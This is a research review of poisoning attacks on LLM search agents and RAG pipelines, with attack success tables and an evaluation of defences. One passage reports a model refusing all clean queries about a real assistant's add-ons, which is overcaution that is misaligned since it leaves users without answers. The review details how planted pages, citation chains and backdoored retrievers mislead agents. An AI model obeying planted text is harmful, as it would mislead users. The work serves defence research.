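Agreement between sources is good evidence only if each source could have disagreed. Suppose a reviewer is three times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and matching reports from three reviewers who work separately multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If two of the three reports are copies of the first, the odds rise only by a factor of 3, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the first reviewer was right. An attacker publishes the same pages whether the claim is true or false, so any number of those pages leaves the odds unchanged.

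Models are often more likely to endorse a planted claim when more sources appear to support it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested this in June 2026 with its SearchGEO framework, which plants pages promoting an invented product or service. Gemini-3-Flash recommended the invention in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source up to three times made little difference. The repeated copies displaced just as many genuine results, which suggests that displacement alone didn't cause the rise.

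In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) separated the effects of copying, wording and outlet more carefully. They showed four older models 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one or three short news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, labelled as one source |
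|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Printing the same text under three outlets' names was enough to make the two small models accept a doubtful claim. Copies didn't significantly affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. It rejected every claim when a note explained that the copies came from one wire story. So it could discount reports that shared a source when told that they did, but an attacker won't disclose this.

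An agent can't distrust every repeated claim, because honest news outlets often republish the same articles. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Comparing text does little to detect copies that have been deliberately disguised. The researchers' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 600 versions that language models had reworded.

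Extra pages can also work by crowding out genuine evidence. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave search agents multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and added paraphrased statements of one wrong answer to the collection, leaving the genuine evidence in place. Across the main models tested, one planted statement overturned 29% to 48% of previously correct answers, and eight overturned 58% to 66%.

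The agents saw only three passages per search, so eight planted statements could easily fill the results. Among questions the agents had originally answered correctly, the share of runs that reached the genuine evidence fell from 53–72% with one planted statement to 20–31% with eight. When an agent reached that evidence, eight statements misled it about as often as one. Runs that reached the evidence may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that repetition harmed these agents mainly by making them stop searching too soon.

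Adding more agents doesn't make the evidence independent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with true but misleading social media posts, several agents read the same feed. Acceptance of the false rumours stayed above 50% both when the agents took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original posts reviewed their conclusions. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) warns against counting agreeing agents as independent votes, because they may share a model or the same retrieved text.

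These results seem at odds with Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra documents barely affected the open agents. The tasks may explain the difference. Few genuine pages discuss an invented software setting, so little contradicts the first false document. An invented product has to compete with established brands that have many genuine reviews, so extra supporting documents may have more effect.

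### Differences between models and kinds of claim

*SafeSearch* and *SearchGEO* compare many models and find large differences between them. For *SafeSearch*, Dong and colleagues built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful advice. In each case, a user asks an innocent question, and the researchers add one unreliable page to the end of the genuine search results and judge whether the answer shows the intended harm. Across 17 models tested in September 2025, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini with a single search to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose its own searches.

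Misinformation was the most effective of the five attack types. With a single search, its average attack success rate was about 73%, compared with 55% for hidden instructions. GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction when it could choose its own searches, but it remained vulnerable to other types of attack. The absolute rates are probably somewhat high because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed.

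SearchGEO tests 13 newer models on 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with six versions of the attack for each request. The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The next table gives the average for each type of attack.

| What the attacker plants | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
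| A false search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An imitation authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

False evidence was far more effective than commands, whereas the KidnapRAG experiments seemed to suggest the opposite. The citation chain worked best, even though the references between its pages make it clear that the second and third depend on the first. Some failed attacks still moved the answer towards the attacker's claim. With the citation chain, this happened in 15% of the cases where the model didn't recommend the product.

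The ASR also varied by subject, averaging about 22% across all six attacks for consumer technology and 19% for legal services, but only 7% for health and 5% for finance. Models may be more cautious about health and finance, or they may have better information about them. Claims that disparage a rival can also be effective. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one false claim about a competing product succeeded in 50.7% of decisions across thirteen agents, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%.

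A score near zero on one benchmark doesn't show that a model is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of SearchGEO's invented products, but Claude Opus 4.8 recommended 30% to 52% of the fake brands it encountered in HAE-GEO. The benchmarks differ in language, products and number of planted pages, and HAE-GEO also counts weaker recommendations. The newest models in HAE-GEO date from mid-2026, so these figures may not hold for later ones.

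SearchGEO's two most resistant models also seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and seems to have relied more on what it already knew. That strategy should fail on unfamiliar subjects, and a small follow-up test suggests it does. In each of ten scenarios, the researchers planted three pages recommending an invented add-on for OpenClaw, an AI assistant. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the add-on every time and gave the user the command to install it.

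Claude refused all ten, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results contained only genuine pages. In eight of those, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate.

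## Whether more retrieval steps amplify or dilute poisoning

Each additional search gives an attacker another chance to get a planted page read, but it also gives the system another chance to find genuine pages that contradict it. Luo and colleagues describe both effects. Repeated searching dilutes a single planted document, but amplifies it once the document influences what the agent looks up next. Some of the apparent conflict comes from grouping together attackers with different goals. Extra steps can help an attacker who wants any wrong answer and hinder one who wants a particular wrong answer.

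### A simple probability model

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose a question takes *h* hops and planted text corrupts each hop independently with probability *p*. An untargeted attack succeeds if at least one hop is corrupted, while a targeted attack that needs its own false fact at every hop succeeds only if all of them are.

Pr[at least one hop corrupted] = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*h*</sup>

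Pr[every hop corrupted] = *p*<sup>*h*</sup>

With *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 3, the first probability is 65.7% and the second is 2.7%, so the same planted text looks very dangerous or nearly harmless depending on the attacker's goal.

A system may also correct itself. Suppose it has a probability *r* of repairing an earlier error at each later hop. The probability that an error occurs at hop *i* and reaches the answer is then *p*(1 − *r*)<sup>*h*−*i*</sup>, since *h* − *i* later hops could repair it. With *r* = 0.5 and three hops, that gives 7.5% for the first hop, 15% for the second and 30% for the third. The chance that at least one error reaches the answer is 1 − (0.925 × 0.85 × 0.7), or 45.0%.

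| Hops | At least one hop corrupted | At least one error left at the end (*r* = 0.5) | Every hop corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 45.0% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 48.0% | 0.2% |

With recovery, longer questions are still riskier for the user, but the risk levels off at about 49%. Errors at early hops are almost always repaired, so most of the remaining risk comes from the last two or three hops.

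A hijacked query breaks the assumption that hops fail independently. In the Kern attack, one false director credit makes the second hop go wrong even though the attacker planted nothing there, and every search for the Tessmark Catalogue finds only planted pages. Let *q* be the probability that the attack succeeds at a hop, given that it succeeded at the previous one. The probability that it succeeds at every hop is then *p* × *q*<sup>*h*−1</sup>. With *q* = 0.9 and three hops, this is 24.3%, nine times the probability for independent hops.

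The chance of recovery falls too, because *r* depends on the system finding contrary evidence, and a search about Kern won't return Ada Moor's biography. Agents get stuck this way even without an attacker. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) labels a run as confirmation bias when the agent finds a wrong candidate and spends most of its searches on it without considering others. For such a run *r* is close to zero, and raising the search limit mostly adds more searches about the same candidate.

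### Multi-hop questions and multi-step pipelines

The number of searches a system makes can differ from the number of hops in the question. A system can search once for a question that needs two facts, or ten times for one that a single page answers. Extra hops add places where an error can enter, while extra searches may only add chances to recover. In the model, a one-hop question with *p* = 0.3 and two later checks, each with *r* = 0.5, ends in an error only 7.5% of the time.

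PoisonedRAG's results on HotpotQA can show the effect of question type but not of additional retrieval steps, because the system searches only once. The table gives results for PoisonedRAG's black-box version, taken from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The last column is an F1 score for how completely the planted texts filled the search results, where 1.00 means the retriever returned all of them and nothing else.

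| Dataset | Attack success rate (ASR) | Accuracy under attack | Planted texts in results (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 27% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 81% | 13% | 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 6% | 0.93 |
| SQuAD | 91% | 8% | 0.95 |
| BoolQ | 65% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions, expanded | 11% | 65% | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, expanded | 20% | 64% | 0.50 |

The first two rows alone don't establish that multi-hop questions are more vulnerable, because PoisonedRAG did equally well on MS-MARCO and better on SQuAD, whose reading-comprehension questions mostly need one passage. On HotpotQA, the model also received almost nothing but planted text, so it had no genuine page for either hop.

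Planted text takes over easily because few genuine passages compete with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that most of 50 Natural Questions queries had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five when there was no attack. PoisonedRAG adds five planted passages per question, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, adds only one.

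The expanded datasets add genuine passages that closely match the question and support the correct answer. With these passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by 51 percentage points on Natural Questions and 61 on HotpotQA, although the system still searched only once. But on the original Natural Questions, most attacks in the benchmark stayed highly effective however many passages the retriever returned. More searching should therefore dilute an attack only if it finds passages that support the correct answer, and a search for a different sub-question often won't.

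### When the query changes

The attacks were less effective against the benchmark's chat system, which rewrites users' questions, but those results aren't direct evidence about longer searches because a chat system may still search only once per message. The same limitation applies to AuthChain's drop from 90% to 61% after three rounds of dialogue. Rewording a question may also do little by itself to stop poisoning, since InceptionRAG's passages still reached the model almost every time when the rewritten question kept its full meaning.

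The benchmark also covers systems that search along several branches, repeat a loop of searching and answering, or decide whether to search at all. Planted texts written for a simple system still influenced several of these designs. The attacks succeeded much less often against designs with adaptive retrieval. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the target questions, which did not reliably trigger a search, so the system did not always retrieve the planted text.

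An attacker can also write text that depends less on the exact question. The simpler version of CorruptRAG repeats the user's question, dismisses the correct answer as outdated and supplies a false one. According to the CorruptRAG paper, a text written this way for "What century do we live in?" would not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the second version, a language model rewrites the text as a more general statement of fact, which is intended to affect related questions too.

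The second version also worked better against genuine evidence. On the benchmark's expanded datasets, it succeeded for 50% of Natural Questions and 47% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 14% and 10% for the simpler version. The tests used the original questions, so they don't show how either version would do against an agent's follow-up queries. But a false fact such as a director credit should suit those queries better than a ready-made answer to the original question.

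### One planted page or one in every search

In Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack by Li and colleagues, the amount of planted text grows with the number of searches. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, a single planted page often has little effect because search agents follow up and cross-check. The attack becomes significantly more successful if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every query and make the entries support each other.

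Suppose an agent makes 20 searches and receives ten results each time. A planted page that appears once makes up 0.5% of the 200 results. If the agent receives one planted result in every search, the planted share is 10%, however many searches it makes. Any search it runs to check an earlier planted result then also returns one, so later searches are no longer independent checks.

That attacker plants 20 entries instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching more. Luo and colleagues suggest measuring an attacker's strength by the number of entries per round, which would at least make the difference visible. Few attackers control every page of results, but one who edits a popular forum thread could come close. In the WARP experiments, the same pages recurred across many related queries, so an edit to one of them might appear in several searches.

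By contrast, Bi and colleagues found that agents that ran their own searches were substantially better at avoiding the invented brands than models using static retrieval. The agents could search for up to ten rounds, while the other models were given the retrieved pages in full. But the agents weren't consistently better at recognising bad evidence or giving useful answers.

One possible reason is that the agents read less of the planted text. A search in this benchmark returns only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent must open a page to read it. Bi and colleagues count an agent as exposed if any visible result from a planted page contains the fake brand's name, even if the name appears only in the title. An agent that sees the title and opens a different page therefore counts as having resisted the attack, although it never had to judge the evidence. That would be an advantage of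 agentic search, but it would come from choosing what to read, not from correcting a mistake later.

### Early and late exposure

Zhu and colleagues measured how much an agent's later work weakens a planted claim. They introduced up to three false documents per run at one of three points:

- At the start, they put the documents in the first list of search results.
- During the research, they allowed later searches to return the documents if they were relevant to the query.
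- Just before synthesis, they added the documents to the end of the last list of results and left all the earlier lists unchanged.

The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, averaged over the same three models for each agent.

| Agent | At the start | During the research | Just before synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | 53.3% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| WebThinker | 27.7% | 38.7% | 87.7% |
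| Average | 40.5% | 44.2% | 85.5% |

This is the best evidence for dilution, because the agents, models, tasks and maximum number of documents stayed the same. If the adoption rate is roughly 85.5% when no research follows, then 40.5 ÷ 85.5, or 47%, of the claims that would have been adopted were still adopted after a full course of research. In the simple model, three later steps would produce this result if each had a 22% chance of recovery.

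The agents may have recovered without finding out that the claim was false. WebThinker compresses what it reads into a memory and writes its report section by section, while DeerFlow keeps the retrieved documents in the notes it passes to its report writer. By the same calculation, about 32% of the claims survived in WebThinker and 64% in DeerFlow. A planted claim might simply have dropped out of WebThinker's memory, in which case a true finding from an early search could drop out too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research may have challenged the false evidence or displaced it, but we can't tell which from the adoption rates.

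Late documents benefited both from the lack of further searches and from supporting a ready-made conclusion just as the agent was about to write one. The middle condition's 44.2% is harder to interpret because agents saw the documents only if a later query happened to match them. The figure therefore combines how often agents found a document with how often they accepted its claims.

An attacker can't normally choose when an agent reads a page, but a page that stays online can turn up both early and late. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, agents searched a pool containing up to three planted documents, and average adoption was 61.0%, compared with 40.5% when planted documents entered only in the first search. Other differences between the two tests may contribute to the gap, but it is consistent with agents recovering less often when they keep encountering the same false claim.

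### One round of searching or three

Luo and colleagues tested agenda seeding, the attack built on an invented buying criterion, in both one-round and longer research. They kept the planted pages, models and products the same, so the results can be compared directly.

The drop in the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2% is a difference of only five runs (10 against 5 out of 80) and isn't statistically significant. Extra rounds clearly led more reports to mention the invented criterion (65% with one round, 95% with three), but the evidence that they doubled the number of bad recommendations is weak.

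Luo and colleagues report the one-round test only for agenda seeding. Repeating it with their praise pages would be useful. Genuine reviews outweighed those pages in the three-round version, but an agent that stopped after one round would have read fewer of those reviews, so the praise might work better. If it did, extra rounds would dilute praise and amplify agenda seeding, even with the same agent and collection.

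### When every search has the same fault

Further searching isn't a useful check if the retriever itself is compromised. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies the retriever, for example by publishing a model that other people download. The retriever works normally unless the user's question contains a trigger, such as the word "author", in which case it ranks irrelevant passages above useful ones. The attacker doesn't plant, edit or delete any passages.

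The trigger stays active throughout the run because the system attaches the user's original question to every query the agent writes. Rewording the query doesn't remove the trigger. Because this one hidden cause corrupts every search, treating the searches as independent in the simple model would badly overstate the chance of recovery.

Xu and colleagues tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points compared with untriggered questions on the same compromised retriever. With one retriever and the trigger "author", F1 on HotpotQA fell from 54.0 to 25.6. The uncompromised retriever scored 55.5, so an operator who tested the compromised one on untriggered questions would have seen little sign of a problem.

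Every drop on HotpotQA was at least 24.5 points, and the smallest drops were on TriviaQA. That fits the idea that failed retrieval does more harm on multi-hop questions, but models may also be able to answer more TriviaQA questions from memory.

The agents could search repeatedly throughout this experiment and still lost much of their accuracy, so repeated searching did not make up for a bad retriever. The figures do not show that more searching amplifies poisoning, because they compare triggered and untriggered questions rather than short and long searches.

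Another version of the attack does harm by causing extra searches. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise which passages tend to come just before an agent stops searching. They then trained the retriever to favour passages that this model scored low, so that the agent would keep searching and use up time and computing resources. An operator could mistake the long search log for a sign of careful work.

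### Deeper research with a similar score

*FORGE* found no steady rise in contamination as research became deeper. In its depth test, three planted documents competed against web results, and the PRISM score stayed between 13% and 16%. This result doesn't support the paper's prediction that deeper research will amplify contamination because each new level gives planted documents another chance to influence the plan.

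The kind of contamination did change with depth. In shallow research, the planted storyline appeared mostly as explicit framing, but at two or more levels, more of it appeared as factual claims. In one example about industrial policy, a report from two levels of research framed the topic around market neutrality and strategic vulnerability, while a report from four levels presented the same storyline as mechanisms and measurements. Repeated summarising seems to have removed the slanted presentation but kept its premises.

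*FORGE* concludes that deeper research makes the attack less visible but no less effective. This is plausible, because readers may question a slanted introduction more readily than a figure in the middle of a paragraph. But the test didn't involve readers, and a false figure is also easier to check.

The score may also stay steady while the number of contaminated claims rises. PRISM counts a framing claim twice as heavily as a factual one, so two contaminated factual claims can replace one contaminated framing claim without changing the score, provided the total weight of the report's claims stays the same. That total may change, since a report with more factual claims has a lower total weight. An unweighted count of contaminated claims at each depth would show whether deeper reports contain more of them.

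The planted documents could compete in every search at every level, so the attacker had some of the advantage that Breadcrumbing relies on. That may be one reason the extra research didn't dilute the attack. A test in which the documents appeared only in the first search would show whether the storyline could last without later searches retrieving them again.

### When each effect is stronger

A fair test of extra searching would keep the model, the questions and the attacker's budget fixed. The table shows how far each comparison does so.

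| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA | The attack and the single search | The questions |
| Static retrieval and agentic search (Bi and colleagues) | The questions and the planted pages available | The number of searches, and how much of each page the model saw |
| One planted page and one entry per query (Breadcrumbing) | The general aim of the attack | The number of planted entries |
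| Early and late exposure (Zhu and colleagues) | The agents, models, tasks and maximum number of documents | How much research followed, and how close the agent was to writing |
| One round and three (Luo and colleagues) | The models, products and planted pages | The number of searches, and so the amount of genuine text |
| Triggered and untriggered questions (Xu and colleagues) | The agent, retriever and collection | Whether the trigger was present |
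| Research depth (*FORGE*) | The agent and the number of planted documents | The number of searches in which those documents could appear |

The exposure test and the agenda-seeding test come closest to showing whether more retrieval steps amplify or dilute poisoning, and their results are opposite. The planted documents probably account for much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues' documents state a complete conclusion, so the agent has no particular reason to look for more planted text and moves on to other parts of the task. The agenda-seeding page raises a question that only the attacker's other pages answer. More research by the agent is therefore likely to weaken the first kind of claim and strengthen the second, although the two studies also differ in their agents, models and tasks.

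Dilution also requires the agent to keep searching, so a high search limit makes no difference if the agent settles on an answer early. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, repeated false statements seemed to do harm mainly by making agents stop before they reached the genuine evidence.

Even then, dilution may prevent only the attacker's chosen answer, not other errors. In the KidnapRAG experiments, PoisonedRAG seldom produced the output the attacker wanted, but it still lowered the search agents' accuracy.

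For the *Northern Lantern* question, what the agent searches for next probably matters more than how many searches it makes. If, after reading the planted listing, it searches for the film's credits, festival screenings and reviews, any of these three searches could return a page that names Moor. If it instead searches for Kern's birthplace, education and other films, it might find three accurate pages that give it no reason to doubt the listing.

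## Checking evidence hop by hop

A system can check whether the page it cites supports its final answer. The Kern attack passes that check because the cited biography supports the claim that Ivo Kern was born in Corvik. The error is in the earlier step that identified Kern as the director of *Northern Lantern*.

A stricter check would reread everything the system collected to see whether it supports the full statement, "The director of *Northern Lantern* was born in Corvik." That check can also pass, because the planted listing and the biography together imply the statement. A verifier could find a contradiction only if the collected text still included the film's own page. To catch the false credit reliably, the system has to check the first sub-answer, preferably before it starts searching for Kern.

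### Looking for hops that fail

HoG-GRAG, the defence by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, examines sub-answers in systems that retrieve from a graph. It takes the question as an ordered list of sub-questions. A small model, GPT-5-mini, answers each one using only the retrieved part of the graph, and lists every answer that the links support, even if other text contradicts it. If a hop has no answer, or more than one, HoG-GRAG flags the question and repairs the evidence:

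- It answers the first sub-question again. If there are several answers, it takes the first and sets the others aside.
- It inserts that answer into the next sub-question and continues.
- If a hop has no answer in the retrieved links, it tries the full graph.
- If the full graph has no answer either, it returns to an answer it set aside earlier and discards the links it has collected since. If it has set none aside, it redoes the previous hop using the full graph.
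- When the chain is complete, it passes on only the links that support the chain.

At the last hop, no later hop can expose a wrong choice, so HoG-GRAG instead picks the answer whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops. Answers can tie under this rule. For a question about when Old Trafford cricket ground opened, 1857 and 1860 scored the same, and the system wrongly picked 1860.

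The researchers tested LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG on two-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The attack followed GragPoison's method, but the planted text also explicitly denied the true relation. For each combination of system and dataset, the researchers kept 300 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

| System | Dataset | Questions flagged | Correct answer restored, flagged questions | Correct answer restored, all 300 |
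|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% |
| GraphRAG | HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| LightRAG | MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% |
| LightRAG | HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43.3% |

The restoration rates of 61% to 85% appear to be shares of the flagged questions, although the paper describes them as applying to poisoned questions in general. They correspond to whole numbers of questions only if the total is the number flagged (180 of 248 in the first row, for example). The last column gives the rates over all 300 questions, assuming the unflagged ones stayed wrong. HoG-GRAG still recovered about half or more of the lost answers in three of the four settings, which is a good result for a defence that needs only three or four extra model calls per question.

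It also did little harm when there was no attack. It flagged 6% to 9% of clean questions, and accuracy on questions the systems had previously answered correctly stayed at 98% to 99%. Simpler defences barely worked. Paraphrasing the question left an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%, and letting the model use its own knowledge left one of at least 96%.

The sub-questions for MuSiQue came with the dataset, and those for HotpotQA came from a separate collection called BREAK. A deployed system would have to write its own sub-questions, and these results don't include the mistakes it might make in splitting the question.

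### A false bridge that fits

HoG-GRAG can miss a false bridge if it is the only answer to its hop and leads to an answer at the next one. In one such case, a user asks which stadium hosted the bowl game in which Jeff Tisdel coached Nevada to victory. The correct chain runs from the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl to Sam Boyd Stadium. After the attack, the first hop returned only the Rose Bowl and the second returned only Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium. Each hop had exactly one answer, so HoG-GRAG flagged nothing. (The Rose Bowl game isn't played at that stadium, so the second answer was false as well, unlike in the Kern attack.)

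The Kern attack could also survive the repair step. Suppose the retrieved links include both directors, so HoG-GRAG correctly flags the first hop as ambiguous. If the model lists Kern first, the repair follows the link to his birthplace, finds Corvik and stops. It never goes back to Ada Moor, because it tries other answers only after a dead end. It then removes the link to Moor from the evidence, so the model that writes the answer receives a consistent chain leading to Corvik.

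Dead ends may also have been unusually common in these experiments. Most of the flagged questions had one, but the graphs held only about 10,000 to 15,000 entities, and a graph that small will often lack the next fact about a substitute entity. A collection the size of Wikipedia would probably include the birthplace of any director an attacker was likely to substitute, so dead ends, the signal HoG-GRAG relies on most, would be rarer.

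The repair also requires the true link to still be somewhere in the graph. That holds when attackers can only add text, but not against LogicPoison, which replaces names throughout the collection.

Checking backwards, from the biography to the film, would reject both Kern and the correct answer, Moor, because neither biography mentions *Northern Lantern*. It would be more useful to run the first sub-question against the full collection, follow every answer to the end, and compare the sources behind the two credits. That would take more work and raise false alarms for films that really have two directors.

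### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, often of one passage each. The model answers the question from each group separately, and the system combines the answers. In one version, the system counts the keywords in each answer, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the passages again. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, so repeating a keyword within a planted passage doesn't raise its count further.

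With this design, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answers to some questions will stay correct whatever the attacker writes in a fixed number of passages, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. When one of ten passages was malicious, the keyword version running on Mistral-7B had this guarantee for 38% of current-events questions from RealtimeQA. Its accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. In practice it resisted more attacks than the guarantee covers, reducing PoisonedRAG's ASR from 80% to 15%.

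The guarantee depends on useful honest passages outnumbering malicious ones, and it disappeared when half the passages were malicious. None of the test tasks required combining facts from different passages.

HODOR, the defence proposed in *InceptionRAG*, also has the model answer from each passage alone and then takes a majority vote. The two halves of the attack's argument are in separate passages, so the model never sees them together. The defence lowered the attack's success rate on every dataset and model tested. In the paper's examples, one of the two planted passages opens with the user's question and later states the false answer as a fact about the proxy entity. That passage might still produce a vote for the false answer, but this is normally only one vote out of ten.

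Unfortunately, honest multi-hop reasoning also needs passages to be read together. Consider how each passage would answer the full *Northern Lantern* question by itself:

| Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|
| The film's page | Unknown, because it doesn't give Moor's birthplace |
| Moor's biography | Unknown, because it doesn't mention the film |
| A planted page stating that the film's director was born in Corvik | Corvik |

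If the system ignores passages that give no answer, the planted page's answer wins because it is the only vote. If the system counts "unknown" as a vote, it gives no answer. Either way, it can't reach "Hallin" from these pages. *InceptionRAG* reports that HODOR's accuracy without an attack drops markedly on HotpotQA, and attributes the drop to this problem.

Larger groups would let the model combine some passages, but the two pages a multi-hop question needs might still end up in different groups. Xiang and colleagues found that larger groups generally raised accuracy when there was no attack but weakened the guarantee, since one malicious passage then affects a larger share of the evidence.

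### The cost of judging passages alone

The drawback of isolation is easier to measure in a milder form, which checks each passage separately but lets the model read the accepted ones together. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, tested a filter that turns the question into a statement and keeps a passage only if it appears to imply that statement. For example, "Who directed *Inception*?" becomes "a person directed *Inception*".

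Kumar measured how well the filter's scores separated needed passages from irrelevant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.93 on SQuAD, where one passage is enough, but only 0.64 on HotpotQA, 0.52 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.56 on MuSiQue. Inserting the correct answer into the statement raised the HotpotQA score only to 0.67. A passage about Moor doesn't imply that the film's director was born in Hallin, even though it contains the word "Hallin".

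The next table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered exactly right. No attacker had planted anything.

| Dataset | All five retrieved passages | Only passages that pass the filter | Only the needed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.0% | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| MuSiQue, two-hop questions | 20.9% | 9.7% | 40.9% |

The filter lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points and halved it on MuSiQue. It kept an average of 1.2 passages per question and discarded more than half of the needed ones. No threshold that Kumar tried solved the problem. Accuracy generally fell more for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models than for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, probably because the smallest model couldn't make much use of the evidence even without the filter. Kumar didn't test models with more than 3 billion parameters.

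A good filter would still be worth having, because removing the right passages would raise accuracy even without an attacker (last column). But none of the practical filters tested did significantly better than keeping all five passages. Kumar's own alternative judges passages in pairs, starting from the one that best matches the question. It did about as well as no filter on two datasets and 6.6 points worse on MuSiQue.

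Other kinds of filter have related problems. *RAGuard* (2026) removes passages according to how much they influence the answer. It notes in its limitations section that this signal weakens on multi-hop questions, because removing a passage can change the answer even when nothing has been poisoned, as removing the *Northern Lantern* page would.

### Asking each passage the sub-question

Much of this conflict goes away if the system checks each passage against the current sub-question instead of the user's full question. Moor's biography alone can't establish where the director of *Northern Lantern* was born, so the system would check it only for Ada Moor's birthplace.

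Kumar tested this on MuSiQue, which provides the sub-questions. The task was to identify which paragraph supports a later hop. The original question gave a score of 0.55, close to guessing. The correct sub-question, with earlier answers filled in, raised it to 0.84, and the score was nearly as high for four-hop questions as for two-hop ones. Systems such as IRCoT already produce intermediate text to guide their searches, so they could reuse it for checking with little extra computation.

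The gain was smaller when a model had to write the sub-question. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.64 when it could read the top retrieved paragraph first, and 0.53 when it saw only the user's question. Even with the paragraph, all of the gain came from questions where that paragraph was one of those needed. For the other 111 of 500 questions, the score was 0.55, the same as with no sub-question.

An attacker who gets a planted passage to the top of the results would create the same problem on purpose. If the planted listing comes first, the next sub-question becomes "Where was Ivo Kern born?", and Kern's genuine biography supports an answer. Kumar's method wouldn't help at the first hop either. The listing and the film's page both imply that "a person directed *Northern Lantern*", so both would pass a check that establishes whether a passage is relevant to the hop but not whether it is true.

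Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into single-hop sub-questions and applying RobustRAG to each, which would also address truth. For "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?", the film's page would count as a vote for Moor and the listing as a vote for Kern. A few independent pages about the film's credits would break the tie, but an obscure film may not have any. If Kern then won, every genuine page at the next hop would support Corvik.

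Guarantees also become less common over several hops. If 38% of sub-questions had a guarantee, independently of each other, both hops of a two-hop question would have one only about 14% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since sub-questions are simpler than full questions and might have guarantees more often. Xiang and colleagues leave the combination for future work.

### Defences at every search

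Search agents don't follow a fixed list of sub-questions, so a defence has to work on whatever each search returns. Choi and colleagues applied three existing defences to every search during their KidnapRAG attack, which leads agents through a series of planted documents. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. RAGDefender removes groups of unusually similar passages. The table shows KidnapRAG's attack success rate (ASR).

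| Agent and model | Dataset | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| | MuSiQue | 66% | 36% | 43% | 74% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 33% | 32% | 61% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | HotpotQA | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| | MuSiQue | 78% | 84% | 13% | 74% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 62% | 73% | 14% | 1% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
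| | MuSiQue | 57% | 37% | 26% | 0% |
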